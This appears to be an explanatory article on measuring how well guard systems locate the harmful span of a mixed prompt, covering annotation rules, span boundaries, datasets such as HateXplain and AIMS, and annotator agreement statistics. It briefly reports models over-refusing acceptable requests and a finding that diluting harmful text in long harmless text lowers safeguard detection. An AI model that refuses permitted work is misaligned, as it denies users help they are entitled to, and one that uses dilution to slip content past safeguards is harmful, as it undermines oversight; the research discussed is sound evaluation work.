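# Ground truth and annotator disagreement in measuring how accurately systems locate the harmful part of a prompt

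## What it means to locate the harmful part of a request

Harm localization is the task of marking the words that make a request to an AI system harmful. People often ask a chatbot for several things in one message, and sometimes only one is objectionable. If a system can tell which one, its operator doesn't have to choose between answering everything and refusing everything. Developers test this ability by comparing the system's marks with reference marks made beforehand by people, rules or other models, and they publish the degree of match as an accuracy figure. That figure depends on both the quality of the system and the choices behind the reference marks, and careful people make those choices differently.

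A *mixed prompt* is a single request that contains both legitimate and harmful elements. A *span* is a continuous run of words, tokens or characters. *Tokens* are the units into which a language model splits its input, such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). An *annotator* is a person who labels text for a dataset. The *answer key* is the set of labels that counts as correct when someone scores a system. Researchers also call it "gold labels" or "ground truth", names that can suggest more certainty than the labels have.

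### Why the location matters

The most obvious use for locating the harmful part of a request is to help with the rest. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, an assistant that cannot fulfil one instruction should be open about that and then attempt the others. In one worked example, a user wants a classified ad for a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people." The recommended reply contains the ad, leaves out the exclusion and explains why. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also allows a model to help with part of a task, provided it is open about the part it is not doing. Operators can also request this behaviour through system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes one that instructs a model to decline the unsafe part of a request and offer a safe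 alternative to it.

These rules assume that a model can tell the part of a request to decline from the part to do, but none of them requires it to output a span. A model can write the roommate ad without marking the three offending words. Testing the assumption directly requires prompts in which the harmful part is already marked.

People who check a system's decisions also want to know which part of a prompt is harmful. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, point out that safety reviewers, auditors or domain experts may need to examine why a system blocked a prompt, to verify that the block fits an organisation's policies or the law. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that audits chatbot conversations in real time and instructs its underlying model to supply evidence spans with each issue it raises for a human reviewer.

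Users also dispute refusals. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for "the best ways to cause the end of the world." Their guard model can show which words drove the refusal and replace them to produce a safe prompt. On average, it converted 60.7% of unsafe prompts into ones that a second guard model accepted. In this example, the new prompt is about how best to understand the concept of the universe, which is safe but a different question. A conversion rate of this kind measures only whether the harm is gone, so a prompt can count as converted even if it loses what the user legitimately wanted.

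Some researchers start from the harmless part instead. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) addresses over-refusal, in which models decline acceptable requests. The researchers use a language model to extract everything harmless from a harmful query and build a cleaned-up version around it. They then submit that version to GPT-4o to confirm that it gets a cooperative answer. This approach raises the same difficulty, since someone still has to decide which words belong to the harm.

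### One label for the whole prompt

Most guard models, the separate models that check prompts or responses against a safety policy, do not locate the harmful part of the text. Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026), who introduce a dataset of prompts with marked spans in *REMEDy*, note that current moderation typically classifies an entire prompt as harmful or safe. Lek and colleagues describe existing guards as models that learn to predict a single verdict token. The 18 guard models tested in the *TRACE* benchmark (2026) usually output a label such as safe or unsafe, sometimes with a risk category and in a few cases with a written explanation. Islam and Surdeanu found that existing training datasets also typically label the prompt without indicating which words are responsible, so they had a language model generate word-level labels to train a guard that highlights words.

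Even a correct whole-prompt label doesn't show a reviewer which part of the prompt produced it. Lek and colleagues fed prompts to several guard models a little at a time and tracked each model's confidence score for the text being unsafe. In a request about credit card details, that phrase largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could flip the decision.

Harmful text can also be harder to detect in a long input. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that pair a harmless task with harmful material supplied by the user, such as a request to translate a document that explains how to build a weapon. When they blended the harmful text with longer harmless text, the detection rate of four external safeguards fell by at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are also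 mixed prompts, but locating the harm helps the user less here, because if the whole document is harmful, there is nothing left to translate.

### One request, three markings

The following request has 20 words, and it will serve as the running example:

> Write a birthday poem for my ex, work out her new address from these photos, and book a restaurant nearby.

Three annotators read it. All of them think it contains something harmful, and each marks a different span.

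| Annotator | Marked text | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "work out her new address from these photos" | 8–15 | 8 |
| B | "her new address" | 10–12 | 3 |
| C | "work out her new address from these photos, and book a restaurant nearby" | 8–20 | 13 |

Annotator A thinks of harm as something a person asks for. Here the harm is the act of finding out where a former partner now lives, and the clause states in full what to do, what to find and by what means. OpenAI's privacy rule for its models has a similar form, since it forbids responding to *requests* for private or sensitive information about people, even when the information is available somewhere online. A can also point out that removing words 8 to 15 leaves only a poem and a dinner reservation.

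Annotator B looks for the words that make the request harmful. Nobody would mark the clause if the user wanted to work out a bird's species or a car's age from photos. The three words "her new address" turn it into a way of tracking someone down, so B marks only those. This is close to the standard that Lek and colleagues set for their own system, that accurate localization should remove the unsafe evidence with as few edits as possible. It also fits another of OpenAI's worked examples, in which a user wants a list of everyone who works at a company called Acme, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card information. The recommended reply declines to share the last four and offers another way to start a business conversation. The objection is to particular items in the list, and the verb that governs the list is harmless.

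The weakness of B's approach is that the marked words are harmless on their own. "Send flowers to her new address" contains the same three words. Islam and Surdeanu illustrate the general point with the word "kill", which is unsafe in a question about killing someone and benign in a question about killing a computer process. A reviewer who saw only the words B marked would have to go back to the sentence to understand the marking.

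Annotator C looks at what the request is for. A restaurant near the ex's home is useful to someone who means to turn up nearby, and the booking depends on the address requested in the previous clause, so C reads the last clause as the second half of one plan. Published rules give this reading some support. Anthropic wants its model to explain how to whittle a knife, but to refuse if the user says the knife is for killing their sister. Similarly, OpenAI says the assistant should decline to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who wants to build one, even though the calculation is school geometry. Anthropic also mentions users who split a harmful task into innocuous-seeming chunks, which is roughly what C suspects here.

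In the knife and bomb cases, however, the users state what they intend, but C has had to infer the purpose of the birthday request. OpenAI tells its assistant to assume best intentions when a request is ambiguous. "Nearby" might mean near the user, in which case the booking has nothing to do with the address. Even an annotator who shares C's suspicion could argue for marking only A's clause and word 20, since "book a restaurant" is harmless until "nearby" ties it to the address. Another could argue for also marking the poem as unwanted contact. C's decision to leave the poem out because writing it does not require the address is reasonable, but so are other choices.

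All three markings are defensible, but the differences between them don't matter equally. B's span is five words shorter than A's and C's is five words longer, so a word count puts them equally far from A. A model that acted on A's or B's marking would do much the same thing: write the poem, decline to find the address, and book a restaurant in a location that doesn't depend on the address. A model that acted on C's marking would write the poem and stop, leaving the user without a restaurant booking.

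### Three questions inside one figure

An accuracy figure for harm localization combines the answers to three questions, and the example helps to pull them apart.

**Is the request harmful?** *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) defines prompt harmfulness as whether a prompt asks for something harmful, which is fixed before any system responds. A, B and C all answer yes. A fourth annotator might answer no, arguing that the ex could have sent the photos as a puzzle with an invitation attached. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) allows for such doubts with a "controversial" label for text whose safety depends on context or on whose policy applies. Policies differ on translation, where Chu and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to stop when it meets harmful material, but OpenAI tells its assistant to comply with limited requests to translate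 or reformat text the user supplied, even if it contains restricted or sensitive content of a kind the assistant would not produce unprompted.

The question *Where is the harm?* is about which part of the request is harmful, regardless of exactly where that part starts and ends. A and B choose the part about the address. C chooses that part and the booking.

A and B disagree only about where exactly the harmful part begins and ends. Whether the span starts at "work" or at "her" is more a matter of convention than of safety, and an annotator could switch from one to the other without changing their mind about the request.

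Suppose A's marking is the answer key, and a span scores only if it matches the key word for word. One system marks nothing, another marks "a birthday poem", and a third marks "her new address". All three score zero, although the first missed the harm, the second detected harm but marked the wrong words, and the third gave the same answer as annotator B. If B's marking were the key instead, the third system would get a perfect score without having changed. Measures that give credit for partial overlap, such as precision and recall, would separate the second system from the third, but they would still mark the third down for matching B's answer rather than A's.

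Some published figures measure only whether a system can tell that a prompt is unsafe, even when the system can also locate the unsafe part. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard model that outputs its verdict along with the phrases that make a prompt unsafe. One version scores 88.00 out of 100 on the test prompts of AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset, but that score measures how well it sorts whole prompts into safe and unsafe, not how well it picks out the phrases.

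Producing a figure that does measure localization takes several steps. Researchers collect prompts and write instructions that tell annotators what to mark. An instruction to consider the user's purpose, for instance, would push all three annotators towards C. Several people then mark the same prompts independently. The researchers measure how far the annotators agree and combine their marks into one answer key by vote, discussion or some other method. In some datasets, a rule or another model supplies some of the marks. The system under test then marks the same prompts, and a program compares its spans with the key and averages the results into one number.

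## Rules for what annotators mark and where a span ends

In most labelling projects, annotators A, B and C would have had to follow guidelines written by the dataset's designers. These guidelines set how long a span should be, which elements of a request to mark and what to do when no span fits. They can therefore make one of the three markings correct and the other two wrong before anyone has read the birthday request.

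### How long a span should be

Some designers want the shortest possible span. Annotators for *LaSEr-Edit* (2024), which presents a method for rewriting the faulty parts of a text, marked only the words they intuitively judged toxic. They had to prefer the "minimum necessary span" to a sentence or a longer phrase, and they could skip a sentence that seemed ambiguous and write down why. By this standard, A and C marked too much. B comes closest, but "her", "new" and "address" are not toxic words, and an annotator could fairly skip the whole request. If the designers then exclude the skipped requests, the dataset loses many of the requests whose harm depends on context, and a system's score on the remainder will probably overstate its accuracy.

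Piano and colleagues take the opposite approach in REMEDy, where annotators mark "steal from a church" and not just "steal". This favours A, though not completely, because "work out her new address" already expresses the act, and an annotator has to decide whether "from these photos" is part of the act or only the means. Two people who both follow the full-phrase rule could differ by three words out of eight.

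Span length can also depend on the case. In *ViHOS* (2023), a dataset of hateful and offensive spans in Vietnamese comments, annotators mark the object of an insulting comparison, such as "dog" in "You eat like a dog." They mark the whole comparison when the object alone would not convey the insult, as in comparing someone's awareness to a kindergarten kid's. B's three words do not convey the harm on their own, so B would have to extend the span to A's clause. ViHOS annotators also leave out conjunctions, so C would have to drop "and" and submit two spans, of eight words and four, instead of one span of thirteen, even though C's judgment of what is harmful had not changed.

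Marking the shortest harmful span works better for insults than for requests. The harmful part of an abusive comment is often a single word. Naming the act in a request usually takes at least a verb and its object, so a minimal-span rule borrowed from research on comments tends to produce fragments that don't identify the act.

Designers also have to choose the unit for marking spans. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021), a competition to find toxic spans in online comments, defined the task in words but recorded the marks character by character, and let raters decide how long each span should be. According to *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a report from one of the competing teams, about 90% of the spans matched word boundaries. Some of the others began or ended with a space, consisted of one stray character or included the "ou" of "You" but not the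 "Y". The team trimmed the spaces, deleted the stray characters and completed the cut-off words. A system that marks whole words loses a little credit for each of these errors, even though they don't reflect opinions about harm.

### Targets and nested spans

A harmful request often has a target as well as an act. In REMEDy, annotators mark "church" as a target location inside the longer span for the crime. The scheme has six kinds of target, including living beings, organisations, places and physical objects.

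The target in the birthday request is hard to mark. The person at risk is the ex, but the harmful clause refers to her only as "her". The words that identify her, "my ex", are words 6 and 7, and they belong to the poem. An annotator could also treat the address as the target and mark words 10 to 12. If the annotator marks "my ex" and someone later merges all the labels into a single "harmful" class, the answer key will treat two words of the poem as harmful. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, for example, had raters sort toxic spans into five categories, mainly to prime them for the task, and then merged the categories into one.

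REMEDy allows one span inside another, which can resolve the disagreement between A and B. A's clause describes the act and B's three words name its target, so a single annotator could record both. In a flat scheme, where each word is either marked or unmarked, A and B contradict each other on five words. Some of the disagreement measured in flat datasets may therefore come from the format and not from the annotators. Nesting is less helpful for resolving the disagreement with C, who thinks the restaurant booking is harmful too. It also gives every annotator more to decide, since each layer needs its own boundaries and label.

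### Words that only look harmful

Some words look harmful but aren't, and most schemes leave them unmarked. REMEDy's annotators label them "harmless", as in "kill the lights", and leave an entry blank only if nobody would find the prompt suspicious. When Piano and colleagues trained models without the "harmless" spans, accuracy on a set of benign prompts that models tend to refuse fell by 18 percentage points for one model, 10 for another and 1 for a third.

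A harmless label would also make A's marking more informative. A left the restaurant clause blank, which could mean that A judged it harmless or that A didn't consider it. With a harmless label, A could record that judgment, and the disagreement with C would be visible in the data. Piano and colleagues introduced the label for ambiguous prompts, but it would be at least as useful in mixed ones.

Quoted or reported harm raises a similar problem, since a person may repeat a threat in order to complain about it. The annotation prompt in *Calling the Bluff* (2026), a paper on harmful chat dialogue, requires the annotator to copy out each suspicious cue, label the speaker's stance towards it as endorsed, rejected, reported, hypothetical or unclear, and abstain when there is too little context. C could use this scheme to quote "book a restaurant nearby" and choose "unclear", which would reflect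 what C knows more fairly than a plain mark of harm. However, *Calling the Bluff* keeps the stance only as metadata, so anyone who takes just the spans from such a dataset loses the stance.

### How HateXplain collected and combined highlights

An older and influential model for this work is *HateXplain* (2020), for which Mathew, Saha and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They wanted a label for each post and a *rationale*, the words an annotator highlights as the reason for the label. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. In a pilot, 621 people each labelled 20 posts, and the researchers kept 253 of those people for the main task.

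Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and selected the groups it targeted. Each post received the majority label, and the researchers excluded from their analysis the 919 posts for which all three workers chose different labels. Workers selected targets for the post as a whole, so they did not mark where in the text each target appeared.

After the labelling, two or three workers highlighted words or phrases that could justify the label in each post that the majority had called hateful or offensive. The researchers tried to return each post to the people who had labelled it, but this wasn't always possible, so some highlights show a worker's guess at somebody else's reasons instead of the worker's own. On average, workers highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, while posts in the dataset averaged 23.4 tokens.

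This order of work makes the highlights depend on the labels. A post that two workers called normal has no highlights, whatever the third worker thought of it. Some of those labels may be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a new model whose predictions differed from HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two specialists reviewed those 597 posts and judged that 335 involved a problematic label, including "normal" posts with derogatory language about a group. They didn't review the other posts, so the count doesn't estimate errors across the dataset. But if they are right that a post was wrongly labeled normal, it also lacks the highlights it should have.

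Mathew and colleagues turned each worker's highlights into a row of ones and zeros, one entry per token, and averaged the rows. They then applied the softmax function, which converts the means into positive weights that add up to 1. In its usual form, the weight of token *i* is exp(*v*ᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*v*ⱼ/τ) over all the tokens, where *v* is a token's mean and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the tokens that most workers marked. The table applies this procedure to the three markings of the birthday request.

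| Words | Marked by | Mean | Share of total weight, τ = 1 | Share of total weight, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her new address" | A, B, C | 1 | 26% | 72% |
| "work out", "from these photos" | A, C | 2/3 | 31% | 23% |
| "and book a restaurant nearby" | C | 1/3 | 22% | 4% |
| "Write a birthday poem for my ex" | nobody | 0 | 22% | 1% |

At a temperature of 1, the seven words that nobody marked receive as much weight as the five that C alone marked. At 0.2, with the same annotations, B's three words receive almost three-quarters of the total weight. Mathew and colleagues, who used the weights as a target when training their models, saw that the weights of marked and unmarked words could end up too close together, so they tuned the temperature on a separate portion of the data. Their "ground truth attention" therefore reflects the researchers' choice of temperature as well as the workers'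 highlights. For normal posts, they gave every token the same weight.

One experiment suggests that such highlights carry over poorly to another scheme. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) made a word list from HateXplain's highlights and marked every matching word in their own toxic comments. On average, the list caught 43.7% of the text in their answer key, and a list made from their own training spans did only slightly better, at 48.7%. But just 7.1% of what the HateXplain list marked was in the key, against 39.1% for their own list. These extra matches suggest that HateXplain's workers often highlighted whole phrases, whose ordinary words then matched throughout the other dataset. The paper instead attributes the poor result to hate speech being a narrower subject than toxicity, but that would explain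 missed words better than extra ones.

HateXplain's posts were also well suited to highlighting. Mathew and colleagues found them by searching for words on a list of hateful and offensive terms, and the three most common content words in the highlights of hateful posts appear in 30% of those posts. A harmful request to a chatbot, such as the birthday request, may contain no such word.

### Harm that has no location

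Suppose the middle clause of the request were "tell me where she took these photos". People ask chatbots to identify places in photos every day, and they also ask for poems and restaurant bookings. The combination of an ex, a location and a plan to be near it might alarm an annotator, but no single part of the request contains all three. The parts may also be in different messages. Piano and colleagues tested their models on conversations in which the user's last message looks benign until one reads the earlier ones.

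Tone can cause the same difficulty. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues describe a sarcastic post that indirectly claims people of some origin are inferior, where no particular words express the insult. For *MuTox* (2024), a dataset of speech recordings, annotators who find an utterance toxic state whether the toxicity comes from specific words or from the utterance's effect. In the first case, they also name the words.

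If the guidelines require a span anyway, annotators may pick different ones for no good reason. In the photo example, one might mark "my ex", another "where she took these photos" and a third "nearby", and none of them could show that the others were wrong. The resulting label is arbitrary, but it looks as definite as any other in the answer key.

*CANS* (2026) includes a forced choice of this kind. The language model GPT-5.6-sol had to mark one span in each response and could not change the toxicity label that another program had already assigned. For toxic responses, it could choose a toxic cue or a "contextual" span, and the researchers say that marking a span as contextual does not imply that its own text is toxic. The caveat is fair, but it is lost if a system is scored against start and end positions alone, because contextual spans then count the same as toxic cues.

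*Detecting hidden harm in long contexts*, the data-labelling company Toloka's account of its own project, describes a similar requirement. Annotators recorded whether the harm in long prompts was implicit or explicit, and they had to support every label with a snippet of text. The snippet shows that the annotator had a reason for the label, but it doesn't establish that the harm is located in that text.

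Span marking doesn't have to force raters to highlight something. In the Toxic Spans project, raters who thought a comment was not toxic, or was toxic throughout, could tick a box instead. About 5,000 of the roughly 11,000 posts in the 2022 dataset have no toxic span in the answer key, although earlier raters had found all of them toxic. That figure overstates how often harm can't be tied to particular words, because the key also excludes text that only a minority of raters highlighted. Still, it suggests that many raters would have struggled if the researchers had required a span.

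The boxes let raters avoid marking a span they don't believe in, but they do not fully solve the problem, because the answer key is a list of character positions and a ticked box has no position. A post that all the raters considered toxic throughout therefore has the same blank entry as one they all considered innocent. The dataset keeps the individual ticks, so a user can still tell the two apart. Raters also used the boxes inconsistently. In 34 posts the key covers the entire text, and Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues suspect that raters sometimes highlighted all of a very short post without noticing. An annotator who saw the whole birthday request as a plan to stalk someone could likewise highlight all 20 words or tick the box, so the same opinion could enter the key as 20 words or as none.

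The "entire text" and "no span" labels also don't work for mixed prompts. In the photo example, an annotator who chose "entire text" would mark the poem as harmful, and one who chose "no span" would treat the booking as harmless. Annotators need a way to link two spans and record that they are harmful together.

Annotators can also do without spans. Those for *ToxiREX* (2026) read Reddit comments in their original threads and write down the main toxic implication of each relevant one. For the birthday request, C might write that the user seems to be planning to turn up near the home of an ex who has moved. This explains C's worry better than highlighting could, but it doesn't show which words a system should have marked.

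### The instruction or the material

Sometimes the harmful text is easy to find, but it is hard to decide whether to mark that text or the instruction that comes with it. Chu and colleagues combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine harmless tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine models. They called a task harmless if its intent, apart from the supplied text, seemed to comply with usage policies.

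Their definition favours marking the material. Without the material, the prompt is just an instruction like "Translate the given context to traditional Chinese", which nobody would refuse. The argument for marking the instruction is that the user already has the material, so a compliant model adds only the translation. Chu and colleagues note that a French translation of a text about ways to bully people could cause harm in French-speaking communities. The instruction also made a large difference in their results. Averaged across the models, 51% of the harmful texts led to a harmful response when the task was translation, but only 7% did when the task was to write posts on the text's topic. An annotator who marks only the material gives both prompts the same marks.

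Marking the material is still the better default. The instruction "Translate" also appears in many innocent requests, and a system that learned to mark it would raise false alarms on them. But annotators who mark the material should also record the task, because the supplied text alone does not determine what the model would be helping with. The birthday request is the reverse case, since the photos may be innocent and the harm comes from what the user wants done with them.

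This choice changes what is marked much more than whether a span starts at "work" or "her". If one annotator marks the harmful text, which averages about 311 tokens, and another marks the seven-word instruction to translate it, their spans share no words. A third annotator who followed OpenAI's rule on translating text the user supplied might mark nothing.

Chu and colleagues did not need a rule for where a span ends, because their annotators labelled whole texts. Two doctoral researchers judged whether each of 400 of the supplied texts and 600 of the models' responses was harmful. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for the supplied texts and 0.89 for the responses. This measure corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

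Apart from a few ambiguous cases, the two annotators differed mainly because one of them did not know an obscure harmful term or because they perceived the severity of a description differently, for instance in sexual content. Better guidelines can help with unfamiliar terms, and ViHOS annotators already check a dictionary when they are unsure of a word. Differences over severity are harder to resolve, because even with a written threshold, annotators must still judge whether a text crosses it. In the ambiguous cases, which made up less than 1% of the responses, the harm depended on context, as with telling someone to "go back" to a particular region. The annotators discussed these cases and labelled them not harmful.

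High agreement on whether whole texts are harmful is weak evidence that annotators agree on which spans are harmful. Two annotators could both call a request to translate a bomb-making manual harmful, but one might mark the manual and the other the word "translate".

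## Disagreement about whether a request is harmful at all

Annotators can mark a harmful span only if they think the request contains some harm, and careful people often disagree about whether it does. A, B and C all found harm in the birthday request. The fourth annotator thought the ex might have sent the photos as a puzzle, and so had nothing to mark. A rule about where spans begin and end would not resolve this disagreement.

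### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often two annotators give the same label. If one label is common, though, they will often match by luck. Two people who each called a random 95% of prompts safe would agree on about 90% of them without reading any. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of prompts on which the annotators agree. The chance term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each annotator assigned the two labels at random but used each as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The table shows invented labels for 100 prompts.

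| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator: safe | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 45 + 35 = 80 prompts, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would say "harmful" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the prompts and "safe" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

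The same 80% agreement gives a much lower kappa when harm is rare. If both annotators called 5 prompts harmful and 75 safe, and each called 10 more harmful that the other called safe, kappa would be 0.22. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. Even if all 103 were among the 161, so that the two agreed on 94% of the pairs, kappa could not exceed 0.75. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of harmful text, and the same is true of kappas computed over single words.

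### Borderline prompts: AIMS

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, measured agreement on prompts that were hard for a classifier to label. Their dataset, AIMS, draws on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts already labelled safe or harmful. They trained three copies of a classifier on a tenth of the collection, ran them on the rest, and kept the prompts for which the copies' average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. WildGuardMix labels 70.1% of these as adversarial, the kind of prompt that hides a harmful goal behind a story or an innocent-sounding excuse.

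Six university students labelled the prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted and rated the prompt completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts. After the researchers reduced the four ratings to two classes, agreement on these 225 prompts was 0.55 (kappa).

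Ferrao and colleagues describe the disagreements as mostly between neighbouring points on the scale, not across the line between safe and harmful. But that line runs between two neighbouring points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful". If both annotators in a pair call half of the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that they disagree about whether a prompt is harmful for 22.5% of prompts. If both call 70% harmful, they disagree for 19%. So on about one borderline prompt in five, one annotator would have a span to mark and the other would not.

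The new labels matched the original WildGuardMix labels on 72.5% of prompts. On 15.2% of all prompts, the students found harm where the original label was safe, and on another 12.3% they found no harm where the original label was harmful. Much of this mismatch could come from replacing one defensible reading with another rather than correcting errors, since the students also disagreed with one another on about a fifth of the prompts that several of them labelled. Ferrao and colleagues have some evidence that the new labels are better. When they trained the same model on the new labels instead of the old ones, its average test score rose from 0.800 to 0.811. This gain is small, and it doesn't show which individual changes were right.

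All of these figures would be higher on an ordinary sample of prompts, because the classifier had filtered out most of the easy ones, on which annotators agree more readily. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 on the safe-or-unsafe question for the collection that supplies most of the prompts in *ArGuard Shared Task* (2026), a competition on harmful content in Arabic. Difficulty for a classifier isn't the only cause of low agreement, though. The test set for *WildGuard* (2024), a guard model, did not go through the AIMS filter, and its three annotators per prompt also reached only 0.55 on prompt harm by Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two annotators. Agreement in AIMS was probably higher because the researchers removed 222 of 1,946 annotations, mostly where students had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or had preferred not to label it.

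AIMS is probably a better guide to disagreement on borderline mixed prompts than the Arabic figure, although it does not report on mixed prompts separately. A request for both a birthday poem and help finding an ex's address could easily fall into the uncertain band, because it gives a classifier evidence for both labels. Suppose a system copied one annotator's spans perfectly on such prompts and was scored against a second annotator's. On about a fifth of the prompts, one annotator would have marked a span and the other would have marked nothing. The system would therefore score around 80%, even if the annotators agreed on the boundaries whenever both marked a span.

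Agreement might be even lower on mixed prompts under the AIMS guidelines, which told the students to identify the user's main goal and describe it in one sentence. The birthday request has three goals. A student who took the poem as the main goal would lean towards "safe", while one who chose the address would lean towards "harmful".

### What explains the differences: PluriHarms

A kappa measures how much people disagree but not why. To study the reasons, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected many opinions on a few prompts in *PLURIHARMS*. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, ranging from harmless (level 0) to plainly harmful (level 1). They selected 150 of the 62,612 versions, aiming to take 64% from levels 0.4 to 0.6. One hundred people in the United States then rated every selected prompt from 0 to 100 according to their own values. A question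 about the weather in Seattle illustrated 0, and one about how to traffic children illustrated 100.

Raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Raters had no such difficulty with the six control prompts, where the plainly harmful ones had an average rating of 92 and the plainly benign ones 7.

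Features of the prompts accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters tended to give higher ratings to prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or criminal activity, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm. They gave more weight to immediate, physical danger. The birthday request can suggest either kind of harm, since one reader may picture an unwelcome visitor at the door and another only an awkward message.

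These results mainly explain why one prompt has a higher average rating than another. Explaining why two people rate the same prompt differently requires looking at differences between the people. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. But these traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. Some traits also changed how much a kind of harm affected ratings. For example, race, sexual orientation and politics all changed how much harm to children counted, though each effect was tiny.

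Li and colleagues argue that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation lies between prompts, but another of their results makes this doubtful. A model given up to 119 numerical measures of each prompt's text, a large number for 150 prompts, accounted for only 39% of the variation. Much of the rest must lie between raters or be noise.

Some of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between people that their demographic details largely fail to capture. Given a person's ratings of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. The error was about 25 points when it was given everybody's average ratings instead. Some of these differences may come from how people use the scale, since a person who never goes above 70 may be no less worried than one who often picks 100. Still, the results suggest that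 a dataset's designers can't expect to predict or remove disagreement just by balancing the age, sex and politics of three or four annotators.

### Two aims of annotation

Whether such differences are a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. *Descriptive* annotation records annotators' own beliefs, as a survey does. In *prescriptive* annotation, the designers write one belief into the guidelines and ask annotators to apply it instead of their own.

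Suppose 100 people read the birthday request and 70 call it harmful. In a descriptive project, that split is the finding, and keeping only the majority label discards accurate information about the other 30 people's views. A low kappa therefore doesn't make the data bad. Some answers may still be careless, which is why Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks.

Suppose the guidelines say that a request to find a private person's home is harmful unless the prompt shows that the person has agreed. The birthday request shows no such agreement, so the 30 annotators who labelled it harmless made a mistake, whatever they personally think. Either they misapplied the rule or the designers explained it badly. Both problems can be fixed, and kappa becomes a rough measure of how well the designers explained the rule and the annotators applied it.

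Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
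| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving people a short definition did not improve agreement. They apparently relied on their own views anyway, as the first group had been told to do. If the annotators of a safety dataset are given a sentence or two about harm, their labels will probably also reflect their own opinions, even if the dataset's designers meant them to apply a policy.

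PluriHarms is clearly descriptive, but AIMS is harder to classify. Its annotators had WildGuard's list of harm categories and had practised on 30 shared prompts, but they also had to use their own judgement to tell clear cases from borderline ones. Its kappa of 0.55 therefore reflects both differences of opinion and mistakes, in unknown proportions.

Scoring a system against a single set of labels makes sense only for the prescriptive aim. Even then, a high score shows only that the system agrees with one policy. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety checks to different policies, examined cases where its verdicts contradicted WildGuard's labels and found that many were not simple annotation mistakes. Some were borderline requests whose correct label depends on whether CourtGuard's or WildGuard's rules are applied.

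### Policies need interpretation too

One objection to relying on a written policy is that somebody still has to judge what it means in each case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges, who must use discretion when principles conflict or give no clear answer. If that is right, annotators who disagree under a policy may be interpreting it differently, and calling one of them wrong only hides the fact that someone chose the other's interpretation.

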